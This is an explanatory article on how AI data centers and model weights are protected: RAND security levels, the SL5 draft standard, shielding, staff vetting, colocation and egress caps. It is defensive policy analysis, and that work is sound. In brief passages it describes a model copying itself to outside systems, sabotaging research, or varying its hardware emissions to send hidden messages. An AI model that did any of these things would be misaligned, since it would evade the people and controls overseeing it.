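# Physical security and location requirements for AI computing and model hosting

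## What needs protecting in an AI data center, and from whom?

Physical security and location requirements for AI computing are the rules, standards and practices that govern where advanced AI models run, how operators build and guard those places, and who may enter or inspect them. A model runs on machines in a building, under the laws of the country where it stands. Whoever controls that building can copy the model, switch it off, remove the chips, or use them to run something a government has forbidden. The field draws on the design of intelligence facilities, export control and arms control. Its main open dispute is whether remote instruments and audits can replace a controlled site, which is a facility where the party relying on it keeps continuous physical control of the entrances, staff, cabling and equipment.

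### Inside the buildings

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. These computers rely on accelerators, chips that do many operations in parallel. Meta, Microsoft and xAI mostly use Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), while Google and Amazon use chips they designed themselves, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Fortune (2026) put the price of one GPU at $25,000 to $40,000. Each server holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors and storage, and the servers fit into racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. An engineer showing an Axios reporter around a test hall in Virginia valued a single rack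 at about $1 million (*What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom*, 2026).

An internal network of switches and optical fiber joins the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one model. OpenAI says the fiber in its site at Abilene, Texas, could circle the Earth 16 times. Far fewer links connect the site to the outside world. Engineers call traffic among the machines "east-west" and traffic across the site's boundary "north-south". Much of the debate about remote monitoring concerns how much an observer can learn from the north-south links alone.

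The rest of the site supplies power and removes heat. Epoch AI estimates that at peak load, GPUs use about 40 percent of the electricity, other server parts 20 percent, and switches and other computing equipment just under 10 percent. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses account for the rest, close to 30 percent. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and transfers their heat to water, and large outdoor chillers or cooling towers release that heat. Power comes from the grid, on-site gas plants, or both, with diesel generators in reserve. The Axios reporter counted almost 40 of these generators at one building.

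This outdoor machinery makes the sites easy to spot and vulnerable to attack. Rows of chillers show up in satellite images, and construction brings in thousands of workers from many firms (about 3,000 at Abilene in July 2025), so such a project can't stay secret for long. An attacker can take a large cluster offline without reaching the chips, by disabling the cooling, transformers or generators, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out. The stakes per site are also rising. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest in November 2026.

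### Training, and two kinds of inference

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It can occupy thousands of accelerators for months and serves no outside users. Inference is the use of the finished model. When customers send requests over the internet, the model must be available at all hours, which limits how far an operator can isolate the machines that hold it. A company also uses inference for research, running its own models to write code, conduct experiments and develop the next generation. This needs no public connection, but it may involve the company's most capable model.

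That last category has grown in importance. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with AI companies on security, treats a laboratory close to fully automating AI research as a primary case for the strictest protection. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) argues that at this stage a model's value comes increasingly from internal research and less from sales to customers. Brookings likewise identifies both training and inference for research as work that carries particular strategic risk when it goes abroad.

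Brookings says that putting a data center near its users improves performance and lowers bandwidth costs, but Epoch AI's calculations suggest that the gain is small for chatbots. A signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds and Tokyo in about 50, while a model that produces 100 words per second takes about ten seconds to write a long answer. Autonomous vehicles and video games may need shorter delays. For most language-model work, however, being close to users is a weak reason to put a sensitive model in a foreign country. Electricity, money and speed of construction are stronger reasons.

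### The assets

Model weights come first on almost every list of things to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains why. The weights are the product of everything expensive about developing a model, including computing that reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense, and to run the model he needs chips and the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in the talk *Security* that a thief can also remove the developer's safety training.

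The size of model weights helps defenders. Weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation, an advantage stressed in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy think tank IAPS. But size alone protects very little. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) treats a link of 100 gigabits per second as typical at a data center's edge, and such a link carries a terabyte in 80 seconds. At one megabit per second, the transfer would take about three months. This is why there is interest in an egress cap, a hardware-enforced limit on how much data can leave a protected system per second.

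*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper, and warns that some of these can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Between 2012 and 2023, such methods halved the computing that language models needed for a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, given the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Much of this knowledge is in researchers' heads and on their computers, so guarding the data center protects only part of it.

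Training data are often less secret, because developers collect much of them from public sources or buy them from brokers. The larger worry is that someone will alter them to plant hidden behavior in the model. User data include customers' prompts and documents and the model's answers. Their loss harms the customers, and a rival who collects enough of the model's outputs can use them to train an imitation. The chips themselves are also valuable. Brookings notes that a smuggler can carry Nvidia's H100 and H200, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal.

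### Ways to lose them

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. They range from exposed passwords and bribed employees to armed break-ins and military takeover. One uses a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. Thiergart and colleagues add another insider threat, a model that tries to copy itself to outside systems or sabotage the research it works on.

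Tampering compromises an asset without removing it. A supplier may alter cables, cooling or power equipment before delivery, or an intruder may change the model weights. Thiergart thinks the temptation to sabotage grows as rivals become more evenly matched, because they then gain less from theft and delay does the victim more harm. Attackers may also try to destroy the facility itself. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East in March 2026.

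The host state can act openly, since its laws may compel a company to disclose data or change how a site operates. Brookings observes that even close allies have their own legal and intelligence systems, which do not always align with American interests. The host state may not need to use those powers, because it has leverage in any later dispute once a company has spent billions on a site it cannot move.

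Two further dangers come from the people who run the site, and neither requires a break-in or a failed lock. Diversion means chips exported for an approved customer end up with someone else. The hardware may cross a border, or it may stay in its rack while a barred company rents time on it over the internet. Forbidden use means the operator trains or runs something that a law or treaty prohibits.

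### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report also introduced the security scale that the field uses. The report sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation, and defines a security level (SL) for each class.

| Level | Attacker to stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who take easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
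| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND makes weaker claims for the higher security levels. It writes that an SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly" claim success against most of them. The evidence is also weaker at the higher levels. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed fairly well about what lesser attackers can do but much less about what states can do. Their opinions on physical intrusion varied widely.

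RAND designed the SL scale to address the theft of model weights and left out sabotage and loss of service. Most of its analysis of states also assumes a foreign power working in secret. RAND warns that a company will find protection significantly harder in a country whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. An SL rating therefore offers limited assurance for a site whose host government might act against it.

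The scale dates from 2024 but is still in common use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied its five classes of attacker to algorithms in July 2026, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites them in a study of models with public weights. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could replace any of its research teams on such work. Google adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of concrete measures, so two companies that cite SL3 may have quite different defenses. There is little public information on which levels companies have reached. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

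### Three parties with different demands

The owner of a model wants to keep outsiders out. Thiergart and colleagues describe the owner's aims in the usual computer security terms of confidentiality (nobody copies the assets), integrity (nobody alters them) and availability (they work when needed). The owner knows what its own machines are doing and does not need to prove it to anyone.

A state that exports chips wants only authorized parties to hold or use them. It may care much more about who rents the machines than about whether thieves take the operator's trade secrets. The United States currently restricts sales of advanced chips to whole countries. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that this affects harmless uses as well as military ones, and suggest that exporters could sell more widely if they could check how buyers use the chips.

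A treaty partner wants proof of compliance from a data center that it does not own and may never enter freely. Researchers call the party that runs the data center the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier must confirm that the prover's declared computing follows the rules and that no large undeclared computing takes place in known or hidden data centers. It must do this without exposing the prover's models, data and code to a rival.

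Suppose two rival states agree to test every large new model for dangerous abilities before deploying it, and one of them builds a site to the SL5 draft. The network has no outside connection, the weights stay in a weight enclave (an isolated part of the network inside one facility), and shielding blocks stray radio signals. This meets the owner's security needs, but the other state can't verify that the owner is keeping the agreement. It can see the chillers from orbit and estimate the power supply, but it can't tell whether the chips are training a permitted model, running an untested one, or standing idle. The shielding that protects against spies also blocks the signals that inspectors could otherwise measure from outside the fence. Giving the rival's inspectors free access would settle the question but expose the weights to the state the owner most fears. The state that exported the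 chips could also object to the site, for instance because a company on its blacklist uses them.

### Attestation, hashes and taps

Most proposals for closing this gap combine three tools. One is remote attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement about its identity and software. The chip signs with a secret key it has held since manufacture, and a distant party checks the signature. The check is reliable only if the key stays secret, and Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial accelerators leave physical attacks out of their security assumptions. This is a serious weakness when the suspected cheat has physical possession of the chip.

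A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file or a stream of data. The same data always give the same code, any change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work out the data from the code. An operator can therefore hand over the hash of a record as a cryptographic commitment while keeping the record private. When the operator later shows the record to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the hash to check whether the record has changed.

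A network tap copies or records all the traffic on a cable. On optical fiber, a passive splitter can do this by diverting part of the light. Cankaya and colleagues propose tapping every link between a data center and the outside world and giving the verifier only hashes of the traffic. The verifier could later demand the matching data for a check in a separate, confidential facility. Their design depends on physical monitoring of the site, because taps miss data that leaves through an unknown cable, is sent by a hidden radio or is carried out by hand.

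## How must a facility be built and staffed to keep out a state's intelligence service?

Taps, hashes and attestation lose much of their value if an intruder can physically reach the machines. The SL5 draft, which Thiergart and colleagues published as version 0.1 in March 2026, describes a building that should keep out the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the draft's web edition in June without changing the version number. The team is working on the next version, according to its project page at MATS, a research training program.

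The draft is voluntary and covers only measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay, or set of additions, to SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### Rooms for classified intelligence

For the building, Thiergart and colleagues borrow from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which sets the American rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). These are the rooms where officials read and discuss the most closely held intelligence. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) turns the directive into detailed rules for walls, doors, alarms and record-keeping. The rules are meant to contain signals that leak from equipment,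 keep unauthorized people from seeing or hearing secrets, and detect anyone who enters without permission.

A government accrediting official approves every SCIF. The official and the site's security manager assess the threats to each room, and the official may accept an alternative to a standard security measure or require additional measures. Prefabricated rooms also need this approval, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center cautions that they may not meet the standard even when the manufacturer advertises that they do.

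The SL5 draft replaces classified information with protected models and secrets, government clearances with company clearances, and the accrediting official with the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. The last change weakens the scheme most because a chief security officer, unlike a government official, works for the firm whose schedule depends on opening the building. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Self-certification may be enough for an owner protecting its own property, but an exporting state or a treaty partner would have little reason to accept it.

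### From the fence to the rack

The outer layers of security, such as a perimeter fence, controlled building entrances and guarded areas around the core, each give the operator another chance to notice an intruder before he reaches anything valuable. Thiergart and colleagues want these layers to influence the choice of site and the layout of the building, because a cramped plot leaves no room for them. The layers offer little protection against drones and missiles, which depends mainly on where the site is.

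The draft distinguishes Red Zones from Black Zones. A Red Zone is an area where people or machines may store or process protected information. A Black Zone has no network path to that information, though it may be in the same building. A terminal's zone depends on its network access, however far it is from the data center. If an engineer in San Francisco can log in to the protected network in Texas, the engineer's desk has to be in a Red Zone too. A company therefore can't fortify one remote data center and let its researchers log in from an ordinary office.

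The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous barrier, so that nobody can climb over a suspended ceiling or crawl under a raised floor. For some wall types, the US specification requires builders to finish and paint the surface from the true floor to the true ceiling, including the normally hidden parts, which makes a later hole easier to spot. The barrier must also muffle sound enough that a listener outside can't understand even loud speech. This soundproofing protects algorithmic insights more than weights.

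The draft bans windows. A window exposes screens to a telescope, lets radio signals out and is easier to break than a wall. If a safety code requires one, it must not open and must be shielded against radio and optical leakage.

Every entrance and exit is a mantrap, a small chamber between two doors that are never open at the same time. A person enters, proves their identity in at least two ways, and waits while sensors check that they are alone. This stops an intruder from following an employee in and makes a borrowed badge much less useful.

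Sensors cover the entry points, and motion detectors cover the space inside. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if secret material is left in the open, or within 15 minutes if staff lock it in government-approved containers before leaving the room. These categories suit paper documents better than computers. The draft doesn't assign server halls to either one, but the five-minute limit looks right for them because the weights on a running server can't be locked in a container. A fast link can carry terabytes in five minutes, so the facility has to rely on the egress cap to limit electronic theft. The alarm is useful against someone who wants to remove hardware or plant a device.

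### Signals that leak through walls

All electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, and the power it draws varies with the work it does. An attacker with a good antenna, or a connection to the power line, can sometimes use these traces to infer secrets such as encryption keys. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of this leakage. IAPS says that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against it, and that independent researchers have trouble checking because the chip designs are secret.

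Red Zones therefore need radio shielding around the whole perimeter, and dedicated power equipment that hides fluctuations in power use from anyone measuring the supply line. All devices inside must use cables. Banning wireless equipment removes an easy way to get data out and makes any radio signal inside the room suspicious. Bastille, which sells radio monitoring systems, cites a case in which someone hid a hobbyist computer with a mobile modem in the network cabinet of a bank's cash machine and gained lasting remote access.

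Machines that handle protected weights directly get a second shield around the rack, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The rack shield is a backup in case the room's shielding fails, and it separates compartments within the room. Thiergart and colleagues also mention that an advanced model might vary the electromagnetic emissions of its own hardware to send messages. They haven't settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels or which TEMPEST category a Red Zone belongs in, and both questions affect the cost of every rack.

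Cables that carry traffic from a weight enclave out of the Red Zone run through hardened conduit or alarmed carriers, even when the traffic is encrypted and goes only to the next building. Encryption hides the content, but someone who reaches the cable could still cut it, study the timing of the traffic, or record the traffic to try to decrypt later.

### Cooling a sealed room

A typical SCIF is an office with desks and a few computers. A hall of AI racks draws far more power, nearly all of which turns into heat that has to leave the room. Every coolant pipe, air duct and power cable makes a hole in the barrier. At 10 gigahertz, the top of the range for shielded racks, radio waves are three centimeters long, so a gap of a centimeter or two around a pipe can let them through. The draft requires that these openings not compromise the perimeter, but it doesn't specify how to build them.

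Sources disagree on whether a builder can apply such shielding to a whole data center. Speakers at a Bastille webinar called it too expensive and prone to failure, because seals degrade and utilities need openings. They recommended monitoring the airwaves instead, which is what Bastille sells. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more optimistic. It concludes that the manufacturing cost of components doesn't rule out any of the necessary defenses, even in an existing building. That conclusion doesn't account for the income a company loses while it takes a running hall apart, and MIRI adds that someone must keep inspecting the added defenses for tampering.

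Two Red Zones may depend on the same chillers, transformers or fire-suppression system, and a saboteur who reaches that equipment can shut down both without entering either. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided how separate these systems must be. They think SL5 may require an updated ICD 705, with supplements for AI data centers and for the offices where AI researchers work.

According to the draft, a company concerned only with the theft of weights and encryption keys could adopt fewer of ICD 705's rules than one that also wants protection from sabotage, runaway models and the theft of ideas. But the draft doesn't specify which rules apply in each case, so two companies could both claim to follow it and construct quite different buildings.

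### Who may go in

Walls and shields can't stop an employee with a badge, so the draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by how much access they give to protected models and critical infrastructure.

Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. At the two highest levels, the company also interviews candidates and their references. Staff at SenL-3 report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, those at SenL-4 also give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 also accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and it monitors staff between screenings.

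Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be there at all times. A bribed or blackmailed technician then has to deceive or recruit a colleague before copying a drive or attaching a device. Two people, at least one of them at SenL-5, must also approve computer commands that carry out sensitive operations on the weights. Keeping two people in one zone around the clock takes nine staff on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave.

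Taken literally, the escort rule would require a researcher at SenL-3 to have a SenL-5 colleague with them all day, because every terminal on the protected network is in a Red Zone. The company would have to employ many escorts or give much of its research staff the highest clearance, which the draft otherwise associates with custodians of the weights. The draft contains no exception, though the Task Force's separate document on sensitivity levels may resolve this.

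Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting system the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but they leave open whether it is enough against a state. A company may search only the records that private employers can lawfully use, while a government can also check an applicant's answers against its intelligence files. An intelligence service with years to prepare can give a recruit a clean history or approach an employee after he has passed the screening, and a questionnaire is weak against both. Companies may therefore need government help through classified contracts, shared information or a new law.

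Privacy law may also limit the monitoring. The draft names California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, and Illinois as states where restrictions could make it difficult. Since 2021, the American SCIF rules have included a chapter on officers of close allies who work inside US facilities, but Thiergart and colleagues have yet to work out equivalent screening for employees who aren't US citizens, or for offices abroad.

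### Designing people out

Frequent hardware failures make the staffing rules hard to follow. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), reports that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. Each repair can bring people, tools and spare parts through the mantrap, and each part is a chance to smuggle in altered hardware.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) proposes a facility designed to avoid most of that traffic. Comer and Young started from the losses an owner must avoid and cut every process step and feature that seemed unnecessary. The result resembles a factory, with custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, few physical inputs and very few people on site. Its users must accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has limited upside,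 which challenges the idea of an overlay. Their evidence is a design exercise with favorable comments from an executive, so it shows that the approach appeals to some decision-makers but not whether such a building would work.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) develops a similar idea for sites that run finished models. Its design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. RAND says operators could build such centers today with proven technologies, but it recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes, so its claim rests on confidence in the components rather than experience with a finished site. The limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would suit national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. The design would be a poor fit for research laboratories,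 the main users for whom the SL5 draft is written, because their code changes constantly.

### Why the decisions come first

An operator can easily add cameras to a finished hall, but adding a continuous shield would mean opening walls, rerouting pipes and cables, and moving running machines. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wants security plans to go to the accrediting official before anyone designs the building, orders materials or signs contracts.

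A facility also needs security during construction, because an agent who hides a device in an unfinished wall doesn't have to get past the completed building's mantrap. The American specification for SCIFs abroad covers the workers on the site and the purchase, transport and storage of building materials. Data centers are usually built very differently. The Security Industry Association (2025) describes campuses that open in overlapping phases, with live racks and guards next to heavy construction work. On a site the size of Abilene, an intelligence service would have many people to approach.

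IAPS finds that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features can't be added afterwards. The SL5 Task Force takes this into account in its plan for laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to do so. Six months may be enough to move machines and change procedures, but not to construct a building, vet a workforce or add new security features to a chip, so a company that wants the option has to spend money before it knows whether it will need it.

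Current budgets leave little room for defenses against a state's intelligence service. The Security Industry Association puts physical protection at 5 percent or less of the construction budget at many data centers, and at under 1 percent for some major companies building at scale. On a $1 billion building, that means at most $50 million, and in some cases less than $10 million. Companies often trim these measures in a late round of cost-cutting or copy them from outdated specifications. The association represents firms that sell security equipment and would gain from larger budgets, but its figures are consistent with an industry that is building in a hurry.

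Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate what an SL5 building would cost or how long it would delay a project. This is a serious gap, since the main objection to strict rules concerns cost and speed. In a separate report on how government could promote better security at AI companies, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm American competitiveness. By contrast, IAPS argues that a company bears only part of the harm from a breach, with the rest falling on national security and on its competitors. A company left to itself will therefore probably spend too little on security.

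The objection has more force against some rules than others. A company pays for walls and shielding mostly once, when it builds, but escorts, paired staff and inspections are daily expenses that also affect researchers' work. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the burden by confining the strictest software rules to the weight enclaves, where nobody may write and test code interactively. Elsewhere on the protected network, researchers and AI models can run quick experiments in confined environments without a full human review, though the researchers still have to work in a windowless room behind a mantrap.

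### What operators and standards cover now

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data center that trains advanced models. The standards include SP 800-53 and other NIST publications, as well as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, which auditors use to certify or assess many companies. The paper concludes that the standards work in the settings they were written for, which don't include AI training. Outside classified environments, they rarely require adequate protection against electromagnetic leakage. They also rely on the operator being able to inspect traffic as it crosses the site's boundary, but most traffic in an AI cluster flows between machines inside the site.

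According to the Foundation for American Innovation, laboratories and operators can therefore either treat an AI site like any other data center or improvise their own controls, which outsiders have no consistent way to assess. The foundation recommends overlays on existing standards, the approach the SL5 Task Force took in its draft a month later. The foundation's analysis covers only sites with one owner and one tenant, so it leaves out many commercial buildings.

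NIST has begun writing security guidance for AI data centers, starting with the computers. Guo and Tomlinson's draft of SP 800-239, which NIST opened for comment from July 27 to September 25, 2026, covers access, management, computation and storage. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort, and it has no counterpart to the SL5 rules on walls, doors and shielding. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data center security lacks established standards, and they recommend building security in from the start.

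Other documents are in preparation. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop lists talks on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's AI office. A standard for SL3 may matter sooner than one for SL5, because SL3 is closer to the level at which Thiergart placed most leading laboratories.

Less is public about what companies have built. Thiergart and colleagues thank contributors including OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO. According to the draft, being listed doesn't imply endorsement, so the list shows interest at both companies but is not evidence of adoption. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a 2025 report that found that neither existing data centers nor AI labs were secure enough to stop a state from stealing weights.

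In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, 84 percent of respondents had changed their physical security requirements in the previous one to two years. Human threats, from inside or outside, overtook ransomware as the leading concern for the first time in ten years, by 61 percent to 58 percent. The survey covers data centers in general, and a change in requirements could be anything from a new badge system to a new fence. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) is also general guidance, not written specifically for sites that expect a hostile intelligence service.

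### Rival tenants under one roof

In many data centers, companies rent space for their own computers and share electricity, cooling and network connections with other tenants, an arrangement called colocation. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) puts colocation at more than 90 percent of public data centers worldwide and about a fifth of global computing capacity, which suggests that many of these sites are small. American and Chinese companies are now looking for space in the same Southeast Asian markets, so an American company's machines could be one rack away from those of a firm bound by Chinese intelligence law.

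Colocation facilities usually rely on keycard doors, cameras and access logs to keep tenants out of each other's racks. Shah and Feldman argue that someone with regular access could get around these safeguards, plant a listening device nearby, or swap an ordinary component for an altered one. Opportunities are frequent because short-term local contractors often do the routine maintenance. They don't describe a case in which a neighbor stole model weights this way, so their argument rests on opportunity and motive, which are reason enough for an owner planning against SL5 attackers to act.

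Customers of a cloud data center may share chips as well as the building. Guo and Tomlinson warn that one customer may find remnants of another's data in a chip's memory if the operator doesn't clear it properly. They also list attacks in which a malicious tenant uses power or heat to disrupt other tenants' machines. They see a three-way dilemma, because users, model owners and operators each have something to protect from the other two.

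The SL5 draft doesn't settle how separate a weight enclave needs to be. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether it should have its own rack, room or building. Each step up in separation removes some of the threats from a rival tenant, which suggests an answer.

| Separation from the rival | What it mainly stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Own servers in a shared hall | Data leaks through shared chips | Neighbors and technicians within reach; radio leakage; shared power and cooling |
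| Locked, shielded racks in a shared hall | Most radio leakage; casual tampering | Technicians who open the racks; shared power and cooling |
| Own room, with its own walls, entrance and staff | Access by neighbors and the landlord's contractors | Shared power, cooling and fire suppression; a landlord who controls the building |
| Own building, with its own power and cooling equipment | Attacks through shared machinery | The owner's staff and suppliers; the host state |

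Keeping a hostile neighbor away from the hardware would take at least a separate room with its own staff. This would also fit the Red Zone model, since the rival could occupy a Black Zone in the same building. An owner that also fears sabotage would need separate power and cooling, which would leave little to share. A US rule of January 2025, now effectively abandoned, would have required companies to keep weights on separate servers from other firms' data, which is only the first step in the table.

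Shah and Feldman ask for standards on facility access, staff screening and the inspection of incoming hardware, and they think companies that handle advanced AI should at least know who their neighbors are. Even that is difficult at present because landlords rarely reveal their other tenants. Vacancy rates have also been close to zero for three years, so a tenant who asks too many questions may lose the space to another.

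## Can a protected model be split between sites or used from a distance?

A company with a well-protected building still has researchers in other cities and computing power at other sites, and it may have customers around the world. Thiergart and colleagues allow for part of this by drawing two boundaries. The outer boundary surrounds the SL5 network, which is not connected to the internet or any other outside network. The network may link several data centers and remote offices if each follows all the SL5 rules, including those for the building. The inner boundary surrounds a weight enclave. All work that needs direct access to the weights takes place inside an enclave, including training, inference, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and research into how a model works internally.

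An enclave can't extend beyond one facility. A company may set up several in different places, but it may not connect them directly over a network. If it wants to move more data out of an enclave than the egress cap allows, someone has to carry the data on an encrypted drive. A researcher in a shielded office in San Francisco can therefore query a model in Texas and read the answers, but neither the researcher nor a second data center can download the model.

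The rule builds on advice from RAND (2024), which urged laboratories to keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems. Under the SL5 draft, each extra copy becomes much more expensive because every site that holds one needs its own walls, guards and vetted staff.

### Links between facilities

Traffic between SL5 facilities passes through inline network encryptors, devices that sit on the cable at the edge of a site and encrypt everything that leaves. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires at least two in series at each connection, from different manufacturers. This gives the data two layers of encryption, so a spy who finds a flaw in one product, or plants one at the factory, still has to break the other. The principle comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), which calls it the "Rule of Two".

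Each encryptor needs validation to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment. At Level 3, the second highest of four, a device must detect attempts to open it and respond by erasing its keys. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure this is enough against a leading state. Government agencies and their contractors can use encryptors that the NSA has certified as Type 1, a higher standard, and the draft suggests these may be preferable if the government cooperates.

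The encryptors are meant to fail closed, so a faulty device blocks the link instead of letting data through unprotected. This protects secrecy, but with two devices in series, a fault in either one can cut the connection. The Task Force has also left open how to provide backups.

A larger doubt is whether anyone can adequately secure a long link against a state, even with several validated encryptors. Thiergart and colleagues list this as one of their three main open questions. Hardened conduit is practical between neighboring buildings but not along hundreds of miles of fiber, so a long link depends almost entirely on its encryption. They raise the question because of its consequences for training, but it also affects the connections that the draft permits between the data center and remote offices, which carry research code, experimental results and model outputs. If a state can read that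 traffic, it can obtain algorithmic insights even though the ban on links between enclaves keeps the weights safe.

### How low must the egress cap be?

In the draft, the egress cap is the defense against an attacker who has already beaten the others. It works even if nobody notices the theft. The time a thief needs to transfer a terabyte is 8 trillion bits divided by the speed of the link.

The useful work that fits through the same opening can be measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) puts a token at about 17 bits, enough to pick out one entry from a vocabulary of 100,000.

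| Outbound limit | Time for 1 terabyte of weights to leave | Text that fits through, at 17 bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 59 million tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 59,000 tokens per second |
| 250 kilobits per second | About one year | 15,000 tokens per second |

The time needed to steal a model is proportional to its size, so a company with five terabytes of weights could allow five times as much traffic as one with a single terabyte and have the same protection. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes frontier weights as hundreds of gigabytes or more. At 250 kilobits per second, a thief could copy out a 500-gigabyte model in six months. The thief may also be able to shrink the weights first, and Rinberg and colleagues point to research on forms that compress better. An operator should therefore base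 the traffic cap on the smallest version worth stealing, which may be much smaller than the files it stores.

Thiergart and colleagues tell companies to choose a limit that makes theft impractical given their model and adversaries, and they list the exact thresholds as an open question. The limit can vary through the day, so a company can allow short bursts at busy times while still enforcing a fixed daily total.

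Text compresses much better than weights, which helps the defender. If the same small language model runs on both sides of the boundary, it can predict each token of an answer, and the enclave only has to send what is needed to correct the predictions. Rinberg and colleagues tested this on a large collection of real chatbot conversations. An ordinary small model cut the text to 18 percent of its uncompressed size, and versions adapted to the topic cut it to 9 percent. At those rates, the 250-kilobit cap would allow roughly 80,000 to 160,000 tokens per second.

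### A research site and a public service

Even the tightest limit in the table, 15,000 tokens per second, is enough text for around 3,000 people to read continuously. Someone who reads 240 words a minute takes in about five tokens per second.

Models working as AI researchers would need more bandwidth. A model that writes 100 words per second produces about 130 tokens per second, so the same cap would carry the complete output of only about 110 copies, or perhaps 600 to 1,200 with compression. A laboratory that has automated much of its research would want to run far more copies. But most of what they write doesn't need to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning before its answer crosses the boundary, combining results inside the enclave, and housing systems that need a lot of data there. The protected model could also send out only a high-level plan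 for an experiment and leave weaker models on the wider network to carry it out.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an earlier proposal for such a cap, would put approved researchers in a building next to the data center and also limit what leaves that building. Much of their data would then not need to leave the site. This would help a laboratory that can persuade its staff to move, but it would undercut the reason for having remote offices.

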